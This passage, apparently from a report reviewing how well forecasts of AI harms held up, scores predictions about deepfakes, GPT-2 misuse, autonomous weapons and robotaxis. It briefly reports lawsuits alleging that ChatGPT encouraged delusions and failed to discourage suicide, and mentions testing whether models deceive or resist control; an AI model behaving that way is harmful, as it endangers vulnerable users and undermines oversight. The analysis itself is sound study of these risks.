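Forcepoint, another security company, predicted that in 2020 ransomware gangs would send their targets "realistic videos of themselves in compromising situations". Bateman reports that authorities in India received complaints of deepfake extortion in April 2020, a small-scale example of the same kind of harm. In June 2023 the FBI warned that criminals were increasingly turning people's ordinary photos into sexual images for blackmail.

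### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites hosted few questions about AI incidents in these years. The table gives those with a known crowd probability.

| Question | Platform | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a national US candidate gets 2 million views in 2018 | Metaculus | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Self-driving vehicle in a fatal US accident, March to December 2019 | Good Judgment Open | 6% | No | 0.004 |
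| Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025 | Metaculus | 38% | No result as of late 2024 | 0.14 if "no" |

The second question comes from Good Judgment Open's *Between 8 March and 31 December 2019, how many accidents* (2019). The answer "none" is right only if driver-assistance systems don't count as self-driving, because on 29 December 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot switched on killed two people in Gardena, California.

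The third, Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, has a similar difficulty. In November 2020 Israel reportedly killed an Iranian nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, with a robotic machine gun that used AI to correct its aim, but a person fired it remotely.

Good Judgment Open also applied strict wording to its 2016 question *Will an Uber self-driving car with a member of the public*. There were reports of an accident that October, but no evidence that the car had a passenger or was driving itself, so the site closed the question as "no".

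A crowd's final forecast can overstate its accuracy, because an event that hasn't happened becomes less likely as its deadline approaches. In Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023), a later question about losses blamed on deepfakes, the crowd's final forecast was 1% and the answer was no, giving a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. But Metaculus also averages a score over the life of each question, using the formula 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. The crowd's average was −51.7, equivalent to a steady forecast of 65%, which would give a Brier score of 0.42. On the 2018 deepfake question, the average of 63.2 is equivalent to a steady 22%, so that crowd was sceptical all along.

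Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, avoided this problem by using the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. The 41 yes-or-no questions mostly concerned AI progress rather than harm. The crowd expected about 17 developments to occur, and 11 did. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. A constant forecast of 27% would have scored slightly better, at 0.196, but forecasters could not have known in advance to choose 27%.

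### Verdicts

For a forecast that something would not happen, "happened" means that the forecast was right.

| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crootof and others: candidate deepfake passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it | December 2018 | Did not happen | Happened |
| Rubio, Schiff and others: deepfakes could disrupt a US election | November 2020 | Did not happen | Happened in limited form |
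| Hwang and Nisos: no significant use in the 2020 US election | November 2020 | Happened | Happened |
| Citron and Chesney: deepfakes will tip an election | 2029 | Not yet due | Cannot be resolved |
| Forrester: deepfake scams cost over $250 million in a year | December 2020 | Happened in limited form | Happened |
| Forcepoint: criminals blackmail people with deepfakes of them | December 2020 | Happened in limited form | Happened |
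| Bateman: no serious threat to global financial stability | July 2030 | Not yet due | Happened |

### Precise terms and something at stake

The 2018 wager was easy to settle because Crootof and Hwang, who each staked a drink, agreed on a precise event, number and date. Precise terms did not guarantee accuracy, since the two took opposite sides and one had to be wrong. Forrester's forecast was also precise, but nobody was keeping the records needed to check it.

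Having money at stake doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In December 2019 Tony Martin-Vegue, who writes about security risk, made 15 checkable predictions for 2020, none of them about AI. He promised to give more to charity the further his confidence was from his results. He reports in Security Boulevard's *My 2020 Predictions, Graded* (2021) that he expected to get 11 right and got 8, which cost him $400. His stated probabilities give a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than saying 50% every time.

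Even 15 predictions are too few to prove that he was overconfident. If all his probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, he would have got 8 or fewer correct about 7% of the time. The events weren't independent, because Covid-19 upset several of his forecasts at once. Hwang's record is even shorter. He was right about both 2018 and 2020, but someone tossing a coin would have had a one in four chance of doing the same.

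## GPT-2 and the predictions that no harm was near

In his correct forecasts about deepfakes, Hwang said that a harm other people expected would not arrive yet. In 2019 researchers issued both warnings and reassurances about GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, which the company at first declined to release in full.

### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text, and by repeating this it could continue any opening a user typed. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) reports that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

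OpenAI wrote that it could imagine people using models like GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing, and abusive or fake social media posts. It therefore published only a much smaller version. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped a delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

None of the four misuses came with a date or a probability. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, told VentureBeat they weren't highly confident that people would use the model for good more than for harm. Brundage had co-chaired the workshop behind the Malicious Use report. Only OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, gave a timeframe, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). He said the technology "could be used for disinformation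 or propaganda" once it matured, and "I'd give it one or two years". The two-year limit fell in February 2021.

Most academic specialists were unimpressed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get publicity. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted by The Next Web, objected that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of.

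Other critics addressed the danger itself. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said "We're still very far away from the risks", according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that people could easily write fake news without AI. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats" after seeing headlines about a robot apocalypse. The press had introduced the idea of an apocalypse, whereas OpenAI had warned of spam and fake news.

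OpenAI had some defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the comparison with Photoshop was misleading, because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI began to release larger versions of GPT-2 in steps, and gave outside researchers early access to the full model to study. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from three versions.

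| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and more of them usually make it more capable. OpenAI said the small gain in credibility from the third version of GPT-2 to the fourth made it more inclined to publish the fourth. In an earlier Cornell test, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

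Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. But when OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but found no sign that anyone was doing it.

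This was weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. The full model became public on the same day, so the previous nine months had mostly tested what people did with smaller versions. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a detector probably needed at least 99.9% accuracy to be usable. Spammers could have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

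The best-known deceptive use of GPT-2 was by Max Weiss, a Harvard student. In October 2019 he used it to write 1,001 public comments on a proposal to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which covers health care for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments, so this counts as a demonstration rather than harm.

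The delayed release can't explain much of the lack of incidents. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and other organisations published models of similar size that autumn. In 2024 Clark, by then at Anthropic, suspected that withholding the model had encouraged replications because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He cited an estimate that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019, and calculated that it would cost a few hundred dollars in 2024. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) put the 2024 cost at about $20.

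### The same warnings in 2026

Clark also scored OpenAI's warnings. He concluded that all four misuses had happened, but mostly with much better models released far later, and that they had so far been less significant than he and his colleagues expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was mass-producing low-grade articles to earn money from advertising and search traffic, which OpenAI had not listed.

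Later evidence supports him on spam, and AI-written phishing is also now common. In 2025 the security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI had written 51% of the spam in its sample from that April. The researchers calibrated their detector by assuming that people wrote all the spam sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the estimate can't show whether anyone had been sending spam written by GPT-2. It also doesn't mean that AI doubled the amount of spam or the number of victims, since spammers may have switched to AI for messages they would otherwise have written themselves.

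Propagandists use language models as well. Researchers at Clemson University studied DCWeekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began rewriting articles with OpenAI's GPT-3 in September 2023, it published more of them, on a wider range of subjects, and readers in an experiment found them about as persuasive as before. OpenAI had expected this gain in quantity. The case also supports Socher's view, because the site had published persuasive false stories before it used AI.

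Fake reviews are harder to count. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 3% of roughly 30,000 Amazon reviews as AI-written in 2025. That figure would include honest reviews that customers tidied up with a chatbot and miss paid reviews written without AI.

The warning about misuse therefore counts as "happened" if it concerned models *like* GPT-2, and as "did not happen" if it concerned GPT-2 itself. There seems to be no well-documented case of criminals or propagandists using GPT-2 on a significant scale, and they are unlikely to start now that far better models are free. Both readings have support, because OpenAI wrote about what people might do with "systems like GPT‑2" but gave these fears as its reason for withholding GPT-2 in particular.

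Anandkumar's reassurance is ambiguous in the same way. She was right if she meant that GPT-2 would do little damage. But if she was talking about language models in general, serious misuse was about four years away, which is hardly "very far".

Which reading is fairer depends on the decision at stake. The critics had the stronger argument about whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2, because what mattered there was the harm GPT-2 itself could do. But OpenAI's view would have been more useful to a government deciding in 2019 whether to prepare for machine-written propaganda.

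Clark's own forecast was roughly right about what the technology would be able to do, but too early about when people would misuse it. GPT-3 came out in June 2020, within his two-year window. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown's CSET reported that opposition to sanctions on China had doubled among people who read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans. But no propaganda campaign of this kind had been documented by February 2021. Clark later wrote that people in his field had "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harms. He thought one reason was that OpenAI had imagined an adversary as skilled as itself, whereas misuse spread only when the tools became easy for anyone to use.

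A stronger warning from 2019 has not come true. Howard told The Verge that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter. Such prose is now common, but people can still find one another's writing, and spam filters still work.

### Killer robots and Mars

The best-known reassurances of the period were about machines turning against humanity. In September 2016, a panel of 17 experts convened by Stanford University published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a report on how AI might affect transport, health care, policing and other areas of life in a typical American city. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", as quoted in a blogger's summary of the report, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016). The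 panel added that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and that such machines were not "likely to be developed in the near future".

Under the ten-year rule, both statements reached their deadline in September 2026. The first held, because AI had not killed or overpowered a large part of humanity. But someone who had put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% would also have expected it not to happen, so the outcome is only weak evidence for the panel's view over that of its more worried critics.

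The second statement can't be resolved because the panel set no test for whether a goal is "self-sustaining" or whether a machine has "intent". AI agents now work on a task for hours without direction, as they did in the 2026 attacks on Swiss organisations, but people gave those agents their goals.

Neither statement ruled out ordinary harm. According to a news story that gotcha! reposted, Stuart Russell agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat to humankind, though he questioned whether the report was too optimistic. A year later he helped make the film *Slaughterbots*. The two positions are consistent, because people can kill one another with AI weapons long before any machine has aims of its own.

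Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in substance at a March 2015 conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. News reports word the remark slightly differently, but no version gives a timeframe. The comparison implies a very distant problem, so ten years is an easy test. The reassurance held, since no AI had turned on humanity by March 2025.

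Headline writers shortened Ng's point to a claim about "killer robots". That version looks less accurate now, because software has reportedly chosen the targets in drone attacks that killed people in Ukraine. But those drones were carrying out an army's orders, which isn't what Ng was talking about. He also implied the problem was too remote for anyone to work on productively. At least some of his peers came to disagree, since AI companies now employ teams to test whether their models deceive people or resist control.

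### Brooks's dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-wrote the Stanford report, took more care to make his predictions checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen "by" a given year, but more often he wrote "no earlier than" a given year or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

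These predictions are about progress and adoption, so this section doesn't judge them as predictions about harm. They are still relevant to harm because a machine can't cause any until it exists. For example, Brooks predicted that no robot would understand its own existence as well as a six-year-old understands other people's until after 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his forecasts had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". He had predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models fit that description. He said he had been lucky with the date and had had no idea it would be language models.

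The wording favours Brooks in one respect, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before then. He could have been wrong about either date when he predicted that space-tourism companies would be making frequent suborbital flights no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the first date and wrong about the second. In the summer of 2026, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He is probably right that no robot will be helping elderly people to wash and get out of bed before 2028, but that prediction isn't due yet.

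Brooks's record is weaker on software than on robots. He predicted that a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns would appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and on the market in 2025. ChatGPT was in public use by the end of 2022, though Brooks could reply that its first version remembered nothing between conversations. He also wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems that each do one job. Within about five years, a single chatbot could translate, write essays and program. He gave no date that could be checked, but anyone who relied on this prediction would have been badly prepared for the misuse of language models.

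### Verdicts

For a reassurance, "happened" means that it was right.

| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: people will misuse models like GPT-2 | February 2029 | Happened | Happened |
| OpenAI: people will misuse GPT-2 itself | February 2029 | Not yet due | Did not happen |
| Clark: language models could serve propaganda within two years | February 2021 | Did not happen | Happened |
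| Anandkumar: risks from models like GPT-2 are very far away | February 2029 | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Anandkumar: risks from GPT-2 itself are very far away | February 2029 | Not yet due | Happened |
| Stanford panel: AI is no imminent threat to humankind | September 2026 | Happened | Happened |
| Stanford panel: no machines with their own long-term goals | September 2026 | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |
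| Ng: AI turning evil is a remote problem | March 2025 | Happened | Happened |

### False alarms and missed warnings

OpenAI could defend its caution by saying that a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. Suppose a threat has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of damage, and a $1 million precaution would prevent it entirely. The expected damage is $2.5 million, so the precaution is worth taking, even though it will prove unnecessary 95% of the time. It would be worth taking at any probability above 2% ($1 million ÷ $50 million).

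Across twenty independent threats of this kind, an adviser who always offers reassurance will be right about nineteen on average, and following that advice will cost an average of $50 million. An adviser who always recommends the precaution will appear wrong about nineteen on average, but following that advice will cost $20 million. Judging advisers by how many correct predictions they make would therefore favor the one whose advice costs more.

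The argument assumes that the precaution works. If it prevents only a tenth of the damage, the probability of harm has to exceed 20% to justify it, and a 5% threat is no longer enough. The stronger criticism of OpenAI in 2019 was that its precaution didn't work, which even someone who shared all of OpenAI's fears could accept. Sam Bowman of New York University told Axios that withholding GPT-2 slowed researchers down "without actually having a real long-term safety impact".

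Unequal costs also don't justify inflating the probability. Whoever decides whether to act already accounts for the size of the damage, so a forecaster who raises 5% to 60% "to be safe" counts it twice. The exaggeration does no harm with the $1 million precaution, because both figures are above the 2% needed to justify it. But if the only effective precaution costs $10 million, it is worth buying only above 20%, and a government that believes the 60% will spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $2.5 million. Understating the risk is also harmful. If a forecaster lowers 5% to 1% to avoid looking alarmist, a government that believes the 1% will turn down even the $1 million precaution.

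## The errors that recur across the predictions

The two verdicts on each prediction show how many forecasters were early and how many were simply wrong. In the table, each arrow goes from the count at the deadline to the count in December 2026.

| Predictions | Total | Happened | Limited form | Did not happen | Cannot be resolved | Not yet due | Failed at deadline, true since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
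| Yampolskiy on incident totals | 2 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks and infrastructure | 5 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious Use report, 19 scenarios | 19 | 2 → 9 | 5 → 6 | 9 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Autonomous weapons | 9 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 0 → 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Deepfakes | 5 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 2 |
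| GPT-2 | 3 | 1 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **All warnings** | **48** | **7 → 20** | **9 → 10** | **17 → 10** | **8 → 8** | **7** | **13** |
| Reassurances | 8 | 4 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 | 0 |

The count leaves out the Malicious Use report's short stories and general predictions, which overlap with its 19 scenarios, and University College London's ranking of crimes, which isn't due until 2034. Four of the warnings, two from Black Hat's survey and two from Rees, did not specify AI.

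Seventeen of the 48 warnings had not come true by their deadlines. Thirteen of those have come true since, seven fully and six in limited form. The other four all concern physical violence: one person attacking with many autonomous drones; swarms of cooperating robots; autonomous weapons in the hands of terrorists, warlords or repressive dictators; and a million casualties from bioterrorism.

The forecasters were wrong about timing more often than about the kind of harm. However, at least eight of the 13 predictions that came true late did so through language models, so most of the 13 depended on one technical development and are not independent evidence. If language models had arrived five years later, nearly all of those eight would still be failures.

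The late harms arrived between about one year and five and a half years after their deadlines. The longest delays followed the shortest deadlines. The deepfake wager allowed about six months and Cylance a year, and both harms arrived more than five years late. If every forecaster had said "within ten years", 11 of the 13 would have been right about the timing. But a ten-year forecast is much easier to get right and much less useful for deciding what to do next year.

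### Self-driving cars

The most obvious candidate for a recurring error is overestimating how autonomous AI systems would be. Self-driving cars are the best test of this because companies announced dates and quantities. The count above excludes those announcements because they were promises about products, not predictions of harm.

In August 2016 Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume" vehicle for ride sharing in 2021 that would need no driver within a defined area (press release reprinted in Electrek, 2016). BMW and Volvo planned driverless cars by the same year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*. General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 (Rinehart, 2024, *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*). In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that he felt "very confident" about robotaxis the following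 year and expected more than a million of them (CBS News, 2019, *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year*).

| Promise | Due | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors: mass-produced cars without steering wheels | 2019 | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Tesla: over a million robotaxis | 2020 | Did not happen | Happened in limited form |
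| Ford: high-volume driverless vehicle for ride sharing | 2021 | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| Lyft: most of its rides in autonomous cars | 2021 | Did not happen | Did not happen |

The Lyft promise comes from Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026), a list of 44 failed predictions about AI. Because the list includes only failures, it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Only two of the 44 were too pessimistic, but some of that imbalance would exist even if optimists and pessimists were equally accurate, because people announce products more often than they announce that a product will not appear.

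Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by car and technology executives, collected in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. He grades strictly, since he doesn't consider a car self-driving if it can call on a remote person for help.

Robotaxis nevertheless became a real business. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, provided 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In September it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone, according to an analysis of state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

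Waymo's business is still expensive to run. Nearly half of the miles it drives in California are without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

Tesla is further from its promise. By November 2026 it offered rides without a safety monitor in seven cities, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) found that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week nationally as Tesla. In December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles in total, a distance a million robotaxis would cover by driving ten miles each. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that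 the total may include supervised driving.

How accurate these predictions look depends heavily on when they are scored. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which had been slow to disclose that one of its cars had dragged an injured pedestrian, while Waymo continued to operate. A year later Brooks, one of the sceptics the newspaper had praised, conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it had reached 15 by October.

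Brooks's reply that people are still involved is fair. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, but some of them asked a person to confirm it was safe to go. Too many cars asked at once, so the replies came late and some cars blocked traffic. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

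The companies therefore expected the human to disappear, but the human's job shrank and moved elsewhere. The same is true of several harms. People chose the targets in the espionage campaign that used Claude Code and sent the Russian drone to a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. A car with a remote helper can still run someone over, so anyone who waits for full autonomy before counting a harm will count it very late.

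Self-driving cars are also a poor guide to the timing of AI misuse, because a taxi has to be far more reliable than a fraud. Suppose an AI system makes one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 rides. At 400,000 rides a week, it would make 40 dangerous mistakes, and a city would soon ban the service. A phishing program that succeeds only once in 10,000 messages would still get a criminal 40 victims from 400,000 messages. Misuse should therefore become practical at a much lower level of reliability than useful automation does, so delays in self-driving cars don't by themselves explain why AI fraud was late.

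### From demonstration to routine use

Forecasters often saw a demonstration and expected the harm to follow soon. The next table shows how long it took. "Routine" means common enough that authorities warn the public about it or researchers find it in ordinary samples. Judgements of when a harm became routine could differ by a year or two either way.

| Use of AI | First demonstration | First documented harm | Routine use | Demonstration to routine use |
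|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing | 2016 | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 9 years |
| Voice cloning for fraud | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 7 years |
| Autonomous targeting | 1990s | 2023–2024 or 2026 | Not yet | Over 30 years so far |
| Driverless taxis | 2015 | 2018 | 2025 | 10 years |

In 2016, researchers at the security company ZeroFox presented a program that wrote tailored tweets containing links, and Adobe showed software that could generate new words in a recorded speaker's voice. For phishing, the first documented hostile use has to stand in for the first harm, because victims rarely learn who or what wrote the message.

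In the row on autonomous targeting, the delay between demonstration and first harm depends heavily on which demonstration is counted. Israel's Harpy could choose radars as targets in the 1990s. If the relevant demonstration is a small drone that can pick out people or vehicles, the starting date is nearer 2020, when the Kargu-2's maker was advertising such abilities. The delay then falls to between three and six years. The date of the first harm is also uncertain, because the earlier possible date rests on Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Bakhmut.

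Seven to ten years is a long time compared with the forecasts, most of which allowed six months to five years. This partly supports the charge that people underestimated deployment friction. But the 2016 phishing program wrote only short tweets, and nobody had yet demonstrated software that could research a stranger and write a convincing email. Some of the nine years was therefore spent inventing better technology, which isn't deployment friction. After ChatGPT made capable language models familiar in November 2022, criminals began advertising their own versions within about eight months.

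Driverless taxis reversed the usual order, with a death coming seven years before they became routine. In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A criminal needs a tool that works at least occasionally, but a machine can cause harm by its own error as soon as it is on the road. Friction can therefore delay AI-enabled harm for years while doing little to delay AI-caused harm, and it may even bring some AI-caused harm forward if companies test unfinished products in public.

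### Attackers who did not need AI

Many of the forecasts did not consider whether attackers would find AI more useful than the methods they already had. People who wanted to embarrass Nancy Pelosi slowed down a video of her. Ransomware gangs broke into companies with stolen passwords, and the man who killed Shinzo Abe built a gun. Even the Russian and Ukrainian armies, which had strong reasons to want drones that choose their own targets, found for a time that controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables was a better way to overcome jamming.

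A new method is worth adopting only if the gains exceed the cost of learning it. Suppose a fraudster earns $5,000 a month and could earn $5,500 with AI, but would lose three months' income while building the system. Recovering that $15,000 at an extra $500 a month would take two and a half years, and the fraudster might be arrested before then. If a chatbot reduces the learning time to a day, the lost income is about $170, which the fraudster recovers in under two weeks. The two cases differ only in the effort required, which fits Clark's observation that misuse spread when the tools became easy for anyone to use.

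Good substitutes for AI delayed harm from it but didn't prevent it. Phishing had the best substitute, because people could write the messages themselves, yet AI took over much of that work once it was cheaper. Harm came faster where no good substitute existed. Ordinary criminals couldn't easily imitate a particular chief executive's voice, and voice cloning led to a documented fraud within three years. Sexual deepfakes appeared as soon as the technology did, because its anonymous inventor first used it to make them.

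This is perhaps the most useful of the proposed errors to know about, because a forecaster could have checked for it at the time. Hwang did so when he asked why nobody had yet used deepfakes in politics, as did Brockmann and colleagues when they observed that most people who want to kill a particular person would choose a gun or poison over a tailored disease.

### Severity and frequency

There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated how common AI incidents would become. Small frauds multiplied, including kinds that Bateman and the experts at University College London had played down. There is less support for the claim that forecasters exaggerated how bad incidents would be, although the Malicious Use report described a hypothetical ransomware outbreak with tens of millions of paying victims, and the best-documented case of AI-enabled extortion involved at least 17 organisations.

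It is harder to establish that the warnings exaggerated severity. Ten of the 48 describe something that has still not happened. Nine of those concern weapons or mass casualties, and the tenth concerns the misuse of GPT-2 itself. Disasters are rare even when the danger is real, so their absence is weak evidence of exaggeration. If a catastrophe has a 5% chance of occurring each year, the chance of eight years without one is about 66% (0.95 to the eighth power). Eight quiet years are therefore consistent with a 2018 forecast of 5% a year, but not with a forecast that a catastrophe was more likely than not in any given year.

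Forecasters described what an attack would look like, but very few estimated how often attacks would happen, which makes the comparison with outcomes lopsided. Readers can easily mistake a vivid story about one assassination for a prediction that assassinations will be common. Still, a government that prepared only for the most frightening scenarios would have been unready for most of the harm that people suffered.

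### The wrong technology

The Malicious Use report predicted that attackers would rely on reinforcement learning, and both it and Gartner emphasized altered images and corrupted training data. Instead, general language models caused most of the damage. Brooks points out that the paper behind those models, *Attention Is All You Need*, had already appeared in June 2017, eight months before the Malicious Use report. But it presented a design for machine translation, and hardly anyone could have known then that the design would lead to models that write ransomware.

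The mistake mattered less for predictions that named an effect than for those that named a technique. "Tailored messages that imitate real contacts" came true, although not through the expected technology. Gartner's three techniques, however, did not include prompt injection. Defenders need to know the technique as well as the effect, so a company that had trained its staff to look for stickers on road signs was no safer from malicious text in an email.

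Reinforcement learning has since regained some of its importance, because AI companies use it to train language models to carry out long tasks. This partly supports the Malicious Use report, but not its description of self-altering malware.

Luu found that the worst futurists applied a few big ideas to every subject, while the better ones knew one field in detail and had learned from their past mistakes. The AI predictions fit this pattern only loosely. OpenAI had a working language model and named the right technology in 2019, but overestimated what people would do with that model. Anandkumar also knew the field in detail, and thought the risks were still very far away. Detailed knowledge of machine learning helps predict what a system can do, but predicting whether criminals will bother to use it requires knowledge of crime.

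### Harms that hardly anyone listed

Thirty of the 48 warnings have now come true at least in part, but a success rate covers only the harms that somebody predicted. It can be high even when forecasters miss most of the harm that occurs, and nobody can say what share of the harm AI has done appears among the 48.

The clearest omission is harm to people who talk to chatbots. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI presented it as safe, especially for children. More than a dozen private suits also accuse the company of harm. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific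 protections". No court has yet ruled on the states' claims, and it will be difficult to show in any single case that a person would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. The suits are good evidence that officials in several states now take this kind of harm seriously, but weaker evidence of how often it occurs.

None of the 48 warnings describes anything like it, although the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written in 1976 that a simple conversational program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. The workshop behind the Malicious Use report asked about deliberate misuse, and it asked mostly security specialists, who are trained to look for attackers. The cases the states describe have no attacker. A customer uses a product roughly as the company intended, and the harm builds up over weeks of conversation.

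Other omissions are less serious. Brooks mentions lawyers and judges who have relied on precedents that a language model invented. Forecasts about deepfakes mostly concerned politicians, but women with no public role soon became victims.

Some apparent omissions only reflect which predictions are examined here. Discrimination and toxic content, a large category in the AI Incident Database, are also absent from the 48 predictions. Researchers were already documenting biased algorithms before 2018, but they were describing harm that was happening at the time, so their work rarely took the form of a prediction.

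### Three explanations for the delay

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most general explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and deciding to use those products, which they call adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work.

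Safety slows deployment further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. For self-driving cars, they argue that each improvement lets a company collect more realistic data, which leads to the next improvement. A chess program can repeat that cycle in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because companies aren't allowed to put a thousand times as many untested cars on the road to learn faster.

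*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, accepts that adoption is slow in areas where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use such points to play down AI's impact. For predictions of misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves identify a more serious limit on the theory. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they apply slow diffusion to the labour market, but write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Attackers don't have to satisfy a regulator or reorganise a production line. On their account, misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can absorb the damage.

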